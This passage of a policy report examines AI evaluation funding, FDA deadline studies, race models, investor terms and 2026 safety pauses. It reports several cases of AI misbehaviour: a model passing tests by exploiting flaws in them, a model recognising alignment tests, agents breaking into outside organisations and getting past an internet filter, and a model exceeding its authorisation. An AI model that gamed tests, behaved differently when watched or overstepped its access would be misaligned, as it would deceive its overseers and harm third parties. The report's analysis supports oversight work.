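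Rules that protect independence can make the shortage worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. This would stop an evaluator from going easy on a company that might hire them next month. But former employees understand a developer's systems best, and a two-year wait would keep them away while that knowledge was most useful. Negotiators have also discussed a ban on working inside two AI companies at once. That would protect trade secrets, but it would leave an embedded team with only one company to study and make the team's access to that company even more valuable.

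Rotation is expensive for the same reason. If a team needs six months to understand a developer's systems and is replaced every two years, it spends a quarter of its term learning. With five-year terms the share falls to a tenth, but the team has longer to become friendly with the people it judges. One compromise is to replace a third of the team each year, so newcomers can learn from the others.

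### When a direct contract is reasonable

Direct contracts can start sooner. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and a pooled fund would need a law, a budget, an administrator and a list of qualified evaluators before it could assign anyone. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release new models about every two months on average, so a committee that took six weeks to assign an evaluator for each model would use up most of that time. A fund could avoid this delay by assigning a team to a developer for a year or more.

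Trust built through earlier work can also improve access. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before it gained employee-like access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic might have shown much less to an unfamiliar evaluator chosen by a fund. A law could require Anthropic to open its files, but it is harder to make engineers explain which files matter.

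Whether it matters who pays depends largely on who will use the results. A developer that wants to find faults before release has good reason to pay for a thorough test, because a flattering report would leave it with a faulty product. A direct contract suits that work, and the evaluator may speak more freely in private. A conflict of interest arises when the developer uses the report to persuade regulators, customers or the public, since a flattering report may then be worth more to it than an accurate one. Developers could continue to hire evaluators for private advice while a fund paid for the reports that other people rely on.

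Until there is such a fund, a smaller one could pay for second opinions on evaluations that developers commissioned themselves. Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for evaluators, recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for checks on the quality of audits. Suppose an independent team re-examined one published evaluation in five, chosen at random, and detected 70 per cent of the careless work in those it checked. An evaluator that skipped difficult tests would face a 14 per cent chance of exposure, which is above the 10 per cent that made careful work worthwhile in the earlier example about reputation. But the developer would have to agree to give the second team the same access as the first before knowing which evaluations would be checked.

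## Do deadlines tied to fees make safety reviews less thorough?

An evaluator with secure funding and no conflict of interest can still miss a fault if it has too little time. The best evidence on deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. For the two decades before 1992 it faced no time limits, and critics complained that it was too slow. Then Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay the agency fees and the agency aims to decide nine out of ten applications by a target date. The target is six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 after 1997.

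The fees can make reviews faster and more careful, because they pay for more reviewers. If one reviewer would need 12 months to assess a drug, two could do 18 months of work on it in nine. In 2008 the fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

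But extra staff can't settle every question sooner. If an important one is still open when the target date arrives, the agency has to miss the date, send the application back to the company or approve the drug anyway. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that the penalties are uneven. Everyone can see a missed deadline at once, and missing too many could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees, while a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. No law obliges the FDA to meet the dates, though, and the 90 per cent target allows it to be late with three decisions out of 30.

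### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Approvals showed no such peak before the targets existed. For other drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress shortened the target, which is hard to explain except by the deadline.

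Researchers disagree much more about whether the rush made drugs less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, a prominent safety warning on its label.

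The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said many were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. At the second group's rate, the first group would have had four or five. The finding depends on the other eight or nine drugs, so a few missing warnings could change it considerably.

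The 2012 study followed 337 drugs and accounted for the disease each treated, how many drugs already existed for that disease, and the company's experience with the FDA. The table shows how the odds of later problems differed for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Later event | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% range |
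|---|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| End of sales of some form of the drug | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are wide because these events are rare. The FDA and companies also issued more safety alerts about the near-deadline drugs.

One objection is that reviewers approve the easy drugs early and leave the difficult ones until near the deadline. Those drugs might have caused more problems however long the review took. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after similar lengths of review before 1992, and found a similar pattern. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because the earlier agency was slower with every drug, so an approval in the tenth month may have been an easy case then and a hard one later.

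In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the 2012 result, arguing that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs and that the data still contained clear errors. In their cleaned data, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written to the journal about the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier positions. With so few withdrawals, a study can easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless.

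In a separate analysis of new medicines, safety problems were 1.9 times as common among those approved near a deadline, with a range of 1.2 to 3.1. There were less than half as many problems among medicines reviewed in under 200 days. A fast review is evidently not dangerous in itself, though the second result also fits the objection about easy drugs, since drugs that raise no questions are likely to be approved fastest.

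### Rushing without a fee

Regulators also hurry to meet deadlines that aren't tied to fees. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, a pattern they call "desk-clearing". Drugs approved at these times had significantly more harmful effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the most rushed approvals. The objection about difficult drugs is weaker here because holiday dates are unrelated to a drug's chemistry, though officials may still choose which files to clear first.

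If people rush before any date that feels like the end of a period, removing the financial penalty would not stop the rushing. It might reduce it, but the drug studies can't show by how much, because the fees, extra staff and targets were all introduced at the same time.

It is also unclear which part of a review suffers. Carpenter and colleagues suspect it is the last stage, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications, and inspectors found that the deadlines encouraged the agency to rush the labels. The FDA was also less likely to consult an outside expert committee about drugs reviewed under deadlines than about earlier drugs. There is weaker evidence that it skipped these committees most often just before a deadline, since that result was significant in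 only one of two statistical models.

The deadlines may have been worth having even if they caused some harm. Suppose a good drug would save 50 lives a month, and another month of review would lower the chance of a severe problem by 10 percentage points, which is the whole gap in the corrected 2008 figures. The extra month would be worthwhile only if such a problem would kill more than 500 people before anyone noticed it. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, but add that the patients they were meant to help were also the people harmed by any mistakes. Delaying an AI model may harm users less than delaying a drug, because most of them can keep using the previous version.

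### How much time do AI evaluators get?

A drug company must wait for the FDA's decision before selling a new drug, but an AI developer usually sets its own release date, often for commercial reasons, and can release a model before an outside evaluator has finished. The evaluator also can't meet its deadline by sending the model back. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of any assessment that relies on non-public information.

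Kalkar and colleagues say that short deadlines, already a reported problem in earlier evaluations, also raise questions about the findings of the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the reports don't measure how much short deadlines affect the results. To repeat the drug studies for AI, researchers would need to know when testing of each model began and ended, and which faults were found after its release. Developers could start by publishing those testing dates in their system cards.

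*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the arrangement more favourably. It says companies bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, depending on the risk, the model and the assessor's qualifications. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, it suggests that a narrow check of the company's own tests may be enough. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but its weakness is that the developer judges how close its model is to the threshold before any outsider has tested it.

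The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that careful checking is slow. Repeating all of a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, so assessors more often repeat only those with surprising, safety-critical or borderline results. Reviewing the whole argument that a model is safe works best when reviewers have time to go back to the developer with questions.

### What a short test can miss

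OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that the depth of testing matters. It describes a UK AISI test of how well models carry out cyberattacks in a simulated network. When the institute let a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent, and it was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger.

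A test with a larger token budget takes longer and costs more. At 500 tokens a second, a run of 10 million tokens takes about five and a half hours, while one of 100 million takes more than two days. The evaluator can start many runs at once, but if it wants to study each result before designing the next test, it can fit at most six of the longer runs into two weeks.

A hasty test can also overstate what a model can do. METR estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People who examined the model's work then found that it had completed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

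A correct score can still leave out something important. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it learned that a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo also read its recorded reasoning and found signs in 52 per cent of cases that it suspected a test of its alignment. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do when it thinks nobody is testing it.

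OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples of a model's work in every assessment and report how much time and computing they used. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, it wants them to describe the result as a lower bound. This would help readers recognise a shallow test. OpenAI also lists the support it gives evaluators, including advice on getting the best performance from its models and access to the models' recorded reasoning, but the list doesn't include a minimum testing period.

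### When the fee and the date are both fixed

Suppose a developer hires five testers for a fixed fee and promises them access to a model 20 working days before its release, which gives them 100 person-days of work. They first spend 20 person-days connecting the model to the evaluator's software, then 40 on the standard tests the contract requires. The remaining 40 are for reading the model's work and following up odd results. The table shows what happens if the model arrives late and the release date stays the same.

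| Working days before release | Total days of work | Setup and standard tests | Left for follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 15 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| 12 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

When the team has a quarter less time, it does over 60 per cent less follow-up work. The evaluator still runs the standard tests because the developer can see whether it has done them. In the last row, the evaluator still delivers every result the contract lists, and the report might look complete.

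The evaluator could hire more people to make up the missing 25 days, but at $1,000 a day that would cost $25,000, which a fixed fee doesn't cover. Extra money wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the new staff would have to learn how the model and the software work, and nobody can follow up an odd result until the standard tests have produced it.

### Ways to loosen the deadline

Earlier access is the simplest remedy. Doing the 20 days of setup on an unfinished version would give the evaluator 35 working days for follow-up before the release instead of 15. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while the design can still change. But the model may change before its release, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators must reassess any updated version. The evaluator should therefore repeat its most important tests on the final model.

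If evaluators were paid for the time a review needs, they could investigate a strange result without losing money. But this helps little when the release date can't move, and it gives evaluators a reason to find extra work, which the developer can't easily tell from necessary work. A contract could instead set aside 25 paid days that the evaluator can use only after describing a specific unanswered question. The developer would also promise to delay the release until the evaluator had answered any such question about a serious risk. Without that promise, the evaluator would be paid to finish the investigation too late to affect the release decision.

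Some testing has to continue after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. They recommend automatic monitoring of the parts that change fast, new reviews after major releases or incidents, and periodic deep assessments of things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture. The evaluator can then do work that didn't fit before the release, but the developer needs to pay for it in advance, or the same testers will already be busy with the next model.

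Testing after release can't replace testing before it if the harm would be immediate, or if the developer has let the public download the model and can't take it back. The drug evidence also suggests that problems can take years to appear. In the analysis that found more safety problems among medicines approved close to a deadline, the median time from approval to the first safety problem was 4.2 years.

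Another option is to assess companies on a schedule that doesn't depend on their releases. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to have a licensed evaluator assess them every six months. A company couldn't shorten that assessment by bringing a launch forward. But at the current rate of a new model about every two months, it might release three models between assessments.

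Fixed dates could also create a rush, especially if every company's assessment were due in the same week of December. Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for drug regulators that could work for AI too. One is to spread decisions evenly over the year, which would mean giving each developer a different due date. The other is to hold back some of the drugs approved in busy periods and review them again before giving final permission. An AI regulator could order a second review of a sample of the assessments that evaluators finished in the last few days before a deadline.

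## Do investors' terms and competition crowd out safety work at AI developers?

Rivals, customers and investors all press AI developers to release models quickly. If a company spends two more months on testing, a competitor may take its customers, its staff or its next round of funding. Several researchers have modelled this pressure as a race, showing how competition can push people to take risks they would avoid if working alone. The size of the effect depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

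### The basic race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its precaution. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

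In the model, how many precautions a team gives up depends on its enmity, e, which is how much it loses if a rival wins. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider n teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the two effects balance:

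e·s/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n).

If the formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The table shows the results of this formula and the paper's formulas for better-informed teams for a race in which μ is 1.

| Whose skill teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
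| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The percentages are the chance of a disaster. In these examples, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. An exception occurs when teams know only their own skill and skill varies more widely, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

The model does not include investors, but they could raise e, because a rival's success hurts a company more if coming second also means losing its next round of funding.

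Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, qualifies this by pointing out that companies that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. Published test results could therefore reduce competition in one race and intensify it in another.

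In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a bigger potential disaster doesn't make competitors more careful, however big it is. Waiting is normally valuable when a mistake would do serious harm, but the prospect of coming second removes much of that value.

### Who gains from speed, and who bears the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time and computing power. Three developers each start by devoting 50 per cent of their computing power to research that makes models more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to paying customers. The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can do machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

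Danger rises with the models' capability and with how fast that capability grows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage, by almost two thirds for each year of research at the starting share. Slower developers therefore know more about safety when they reach the most dangerous stages, but they also spend longer at each stage.

A developer that arrives earlier receives its profits sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, which is worth three times as much as the business each developer keeps whether or not it wins. A developer one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

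A catastrophe at any of the three developers would wipe out all of them. When one speeds up, it considers the added danger to its own business but ignores the equal danger to the other two, so it counts only a third of the industry's loss.

Gan measures the pressure by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The answer is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. The contest for the prize contributes 7.5 points of that. Three developers that had to move at the same speed would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent, because delaying together changes nobody's chance of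 winning.

| | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the developers' joint profits, so it still leaves out harm to everyone outside the industry. A rule that included that harm might be stricter.

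How much of the difference between 75 and 6 per cent comes from the contest? If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If he first makes each developer take full account of the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and the contest explains only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The two causes reinforce each other, so neither figure is the "true" one. The contest also matters less when the danger is lower:

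| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

### Would more safety research be enough?

Gan also calculates what happens if every developer has to use more of its computing for safety research.

| Safety share | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Under a common rule on speed |
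|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much computing for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. Developers offset part of this benefit by racing faster. They raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing and have none left for customers. Gan's figures for more productive safety research imply that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to roughly 46 per cent if developers had kept capability research at 50 per cent.

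A real company couldn't do that, because it needs customers' money to pay for its computers and to persuade investors that it is growing. The developers in Gan's model place no value on customer revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up in response to a safety requirement. The 53.6 per cent figure doesn't show that spending on safety research achieves little.

A single careful developer also has limited influence in this model. If one of the three adopts the very low research share that the common rule sets, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as when the rule binds all three. This is why, in the model, a voluntary agreement that covers audits but not speed, such as the White House accord, doesn't slow the race.

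All these results are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that developers would race at that speed. The model therefore shows how much developers would have to care about winning to behave that way, but it can't show that they are racing or that the race will take 18 months.

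If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, or if the takeoff would take less than about 13 months, the assumed race doesn't occur, however strong the competition. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, below the 12 per cent limit. Those surveys didn't ask about a rapid takeoff, though, and researchers would probably give a higher figure if asked about one.

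### Subsidising computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when computing becomes cheaper, using a model in which developers, unlike those in Gan's, can choose how much to spend on safety. The question applies to investors as well as governments, because a cloud company that invests in a developer may also give it a discount on computing.

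Each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. More safety work makes a disaster less likely, but higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are proportional to

X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ),

where X_s and X_p are the computing it uses for safety and performance. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

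For example, suppose a developer has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, and α and β are both 0.5. A discount lets it double both kinds of computing. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 83 per cent. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 74 per cent, even though the developer does twice as much safety work and devotes the same share of its computing to safety. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

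A discount for only one developer has less predictable effects. A very large discount makes the race safer because the other developers can no longer compete, which lets the favoured one concentrate on safety, but a modest discount can make the race more dangerous. Giving the discount to the more safety-conscious developer isn't reliably better, unless its rivals think safety is extremely easy. If the developers' attitudes to safety differ only slightly, the discount may frighten a less careful rival into neglecting safety.

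Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove them in general. The model also assumes a fixed prize for winning. A developer that earned more from better AI models even without a rival would have less reason to use its cheap computing for safety.

The discounts in this model cover all computing, including computing used to make models more powerful. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future research study discounts for developers that commit to a certain level of safety. They also cite work by Han and others in which both rewards for safe development and taxes on unsafe development reduced risk under certain conditions, though the taxes could hold back useful innovation. Such policies require someone to measure safety. If a cloud company instead gave free computing to a developer's safety team, the developer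 could move the computing it had already set aside for that team to other work.

### What investors' instalments depend on

Investors in AI companies, like research funders, can pay in instalments and attach conditions. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, including up to $10 billion from other investors. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the first $10 billion would come in April. The second payment would be up to $30 billion, but it would fall to $10 billion if, by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026, OpenAI had not changed how its for-profit company divided its profits.

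OpenAI reorganised in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its own share in December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have opposed the reorganisation, but Delaware's decided not to after OpenAI accepted several terms. One required OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when dealing with safety and security. This published safety term came from a public official, while SoftBank's condition concerned who would receive the profits.

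In February 2026, SoftBank promised to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) schedules three equal payments for April, July and October, which could come sooner if OpenAI listed its shares. The only conditions it mentions are "customary closing conditions". SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) shows that SoftBank made the second payment on time.

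Also in February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March and up to $35 billion later. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's explanation that it must pay the remainder once OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares. Amazon could also choose to pay at any time. The technology news site GeekWire examined the contract and found that the companies had blacked out the milestone, the conditions for each purchase and the events that would end the commitment. The commitment would also end if a separate agreement between the companies to work together ended.

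Anthropic's investors have published even less. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google will pay $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic reaches performance targets, but doesn't describe the targets. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026) says Amazon paid $5 billion and may add $20 billion "over time", and gives no condition.

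| Investment | First payment | Later payments | Published condition for the later payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2025 | $10bn | $10bn to $30bn | The higher sum required a reorganisation |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2026 | $10bn | $20bn | Fixed dates and customary closing conditions |
| Amazon in OpenAI, 2026 | $15bn | $35bn | A secret milestone or a stock-market listing |
| Google in Anthropic, 2026 | $10bn | $30bn | Undisclosed performance targets |
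| Amazon in Anthropic, 2026 | $5bn | Up to $20bn | None reported |

None of the published conditions concerns safety. The secret ones might, but "performance targets" sounds more like sales or model capability, and an investor that had negotiated a safety condition would have good reason to advertise it.

### How much pressure an instalment creates

If a developer misses a target and the deal falls through, it loses less than the full investment because it keeps the shares it would have sold. It can try to sell them to another investor, though possibly at a lower price.

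For example, suppose a developer is about to receive $10 billion for reaching a sales target, but two more months of safety testing would make it miss the deadline. It could raise the money elsewhere, but only at a share price 20 per cent lower. It would then have to give up shares worth $12.5 billion to raise $10 billion, so the delay would cost its existing owners $2.5 billion. If the fault that testing might find would cost the company $50 billion, the delay makes financial sense only if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 5 percentage points. If the same fault would cost society $500 billion, lowering its chance by just over half a percentage point would justify the delay. The company therefore has a financial reason to skip many tests that would be worthwhile for society.

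The pressure depends on how well the developer is doing. A company whose value is rising can easily replace an investor, and the investor may be eager to pay. According to an Amazon filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Amazon would pay the same price per share for its later purchase of OpenAI shares as for its first, even after a listing. If the shares became more valuable, Amazon would gain by buying early. A company that is short of money and falling behind can't rely on finding eager investors. It may need the instalment to survive, and it is also the most tempted to shorten its tests.

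Amazon paid early. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion by the beginning of August. OpenAI may have reached the secret milestone, or Amazon may have chosen to buy anyway. The payment doesn't show whether the milestone made OpenAI hurry.

An investor could remove some of the pressure without learning to judge safety. The contract could extend each deadline by the length of any pause made for safety reasons. If a developer paused for two months, a target for December would move to February. The developer would still lose two months of sales, but not the instalment. Because a developer might claim a safety pause when its product was just late, an evaluator independent of both sides would have to confirm the reason for the pause.

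### Promises about computing power

A developer's safety team also competes with its other teams for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it referred to the computing OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for his developers, the promised amount would shrink from a fifth of the total to a twentieth after one year and about 1 per cent after two. The promise also did not specify how much the team would get each year.

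In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned that month and said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

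The sources were mostly anonymous, and people who leave a company after a dispute may stress its failures. But Leike made his complaint under his own name, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would contradict the report. The episode is fairly good evidence that product work took priority over safety work for computing at one company, in one year. It doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on safety in total, since other teams also worked on safety.

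A promise of this kind is easier to break when nobody outside the company can check it. OpenAI could have published how many chip-hours the team used each quarter, though it could still have counted some product work as safety work.

### Shares and executive pay

Much of the pay at AI developers comes as shares or similar rights, which gives staff a personal interest in the company's growth. An employee with shares worth $2 million loses $200,000 if a delayed release reduces the company's value by 10%. Shares can also encourage staff to guard against disasters that would destroy the company, but they give staff less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

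Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms also gave departing employees a reason to keep quiet. In May of that year, Vox reported that they risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose accounted for most of his family's wealth.

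Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have existed. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The old terms could have suppressed warnings even if the company never enforced them, because employees had to decide whether to speak before knowing what it would do. Dropping the terms removed a penalty for speaking, but current staff still depend on the company for their jobs and future shares.

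Companies can also reward executives for reducing risk. The clearest example is Microsoft, which develops its own AI models and is one of OpenAI's largest investors. After hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced in 2024 that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance portion of senior executives' annual bonuses. Most of their pay comes as shares, so much less than a third of their total pay was at stake. The scheme covers security in general and doesn't reward executives for finding dangerous behaviour in AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published comparable schemes for AI safety.

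Such a bonus would need careful design, because executives who earned more when the company reported fewer incidents could raise their pay by looking less hard for them. As with research milestones, it would be safer to reward them for following a procedure, such as completing agreed tests before each release and promptly disclosing what went wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time and possibly revenue for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training exercises for several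 weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

In September another OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic has also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

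These decisions count against the simplest version of the race model, in which a company never slows down while its rivals are close behind. Both companies stopped profitable work although no law required it. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, the engineers alone would cost $75 million a year, which is a large sum for the field and more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round for all its grantees.

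But most of the pauses followed incidents, and the companies had selfish reasons to act. An agent that breaks into other companies' computers can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, and businesses are unlikely to buy a model that ignores its instructions. Some of Anthropic's 150 engineers may also be doing work that customers want, since reliability and privacy help to sell a product. The pauses show that developers respond to danger when it is visible and threatens their own business. They are much weaker evidence of how developers respond to risks that are uncertain, slow to appear or mostly borne by others, which are the ones Gan's developers neglect.

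The shelved release is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had used the model. But a model that exceeds its authority is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. A harder test of that caution would be a model that customers loved and that worked as expected, but which evaluators thought could help someone make a biological weapon.

We can also learn little from the pauses about the effect of investors' terms. By the time OpenAI announced the first one, Amazon had already paid its $35 billion, and SoftBank's last instalment depended on a date in October, not on a product, so stopping doesn't seem to have put either payment at risk. Anthropic may have had more to lose, since Google's $30 billion depended on performance targets, but outsiders can't tell whether a few weeks' delay affected those targets. To learn whether such targets discourage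 caution, researchers would need to see the contracts and compare what developers do shortly before a large payment with what they do afterwards.

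## What makes companies that deploy AI pay for careful testing?

Companies that deploy AI often pay for its mistakes, whoever trained the model. *The coverage gap*, an aicentral blog post on insurance, describes how Air Canada had to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented. Costs like this give deployers a reason to test a system before they launch it.

Deployers know what their customers ask and what damage an error would do, so they can look for faults the developer wouldn't think of. But they rarely see how the developer trained the model, and the developer may change the model after they test it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns government contractors that they may depend on the model's provider to tell them about changes and security incidents.

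Testing can also help a deployer's rivals. Suppose five travel agencies build chatbots on the same model, and a $50,000 test would reveal a fault that will cost each of them $30,000. If the provider then fixed the model, the test would save the five agencies a total of $150,000. But no single agency would save enough to pay for the test, and each would rather let the others pay.

### Competition between deployers

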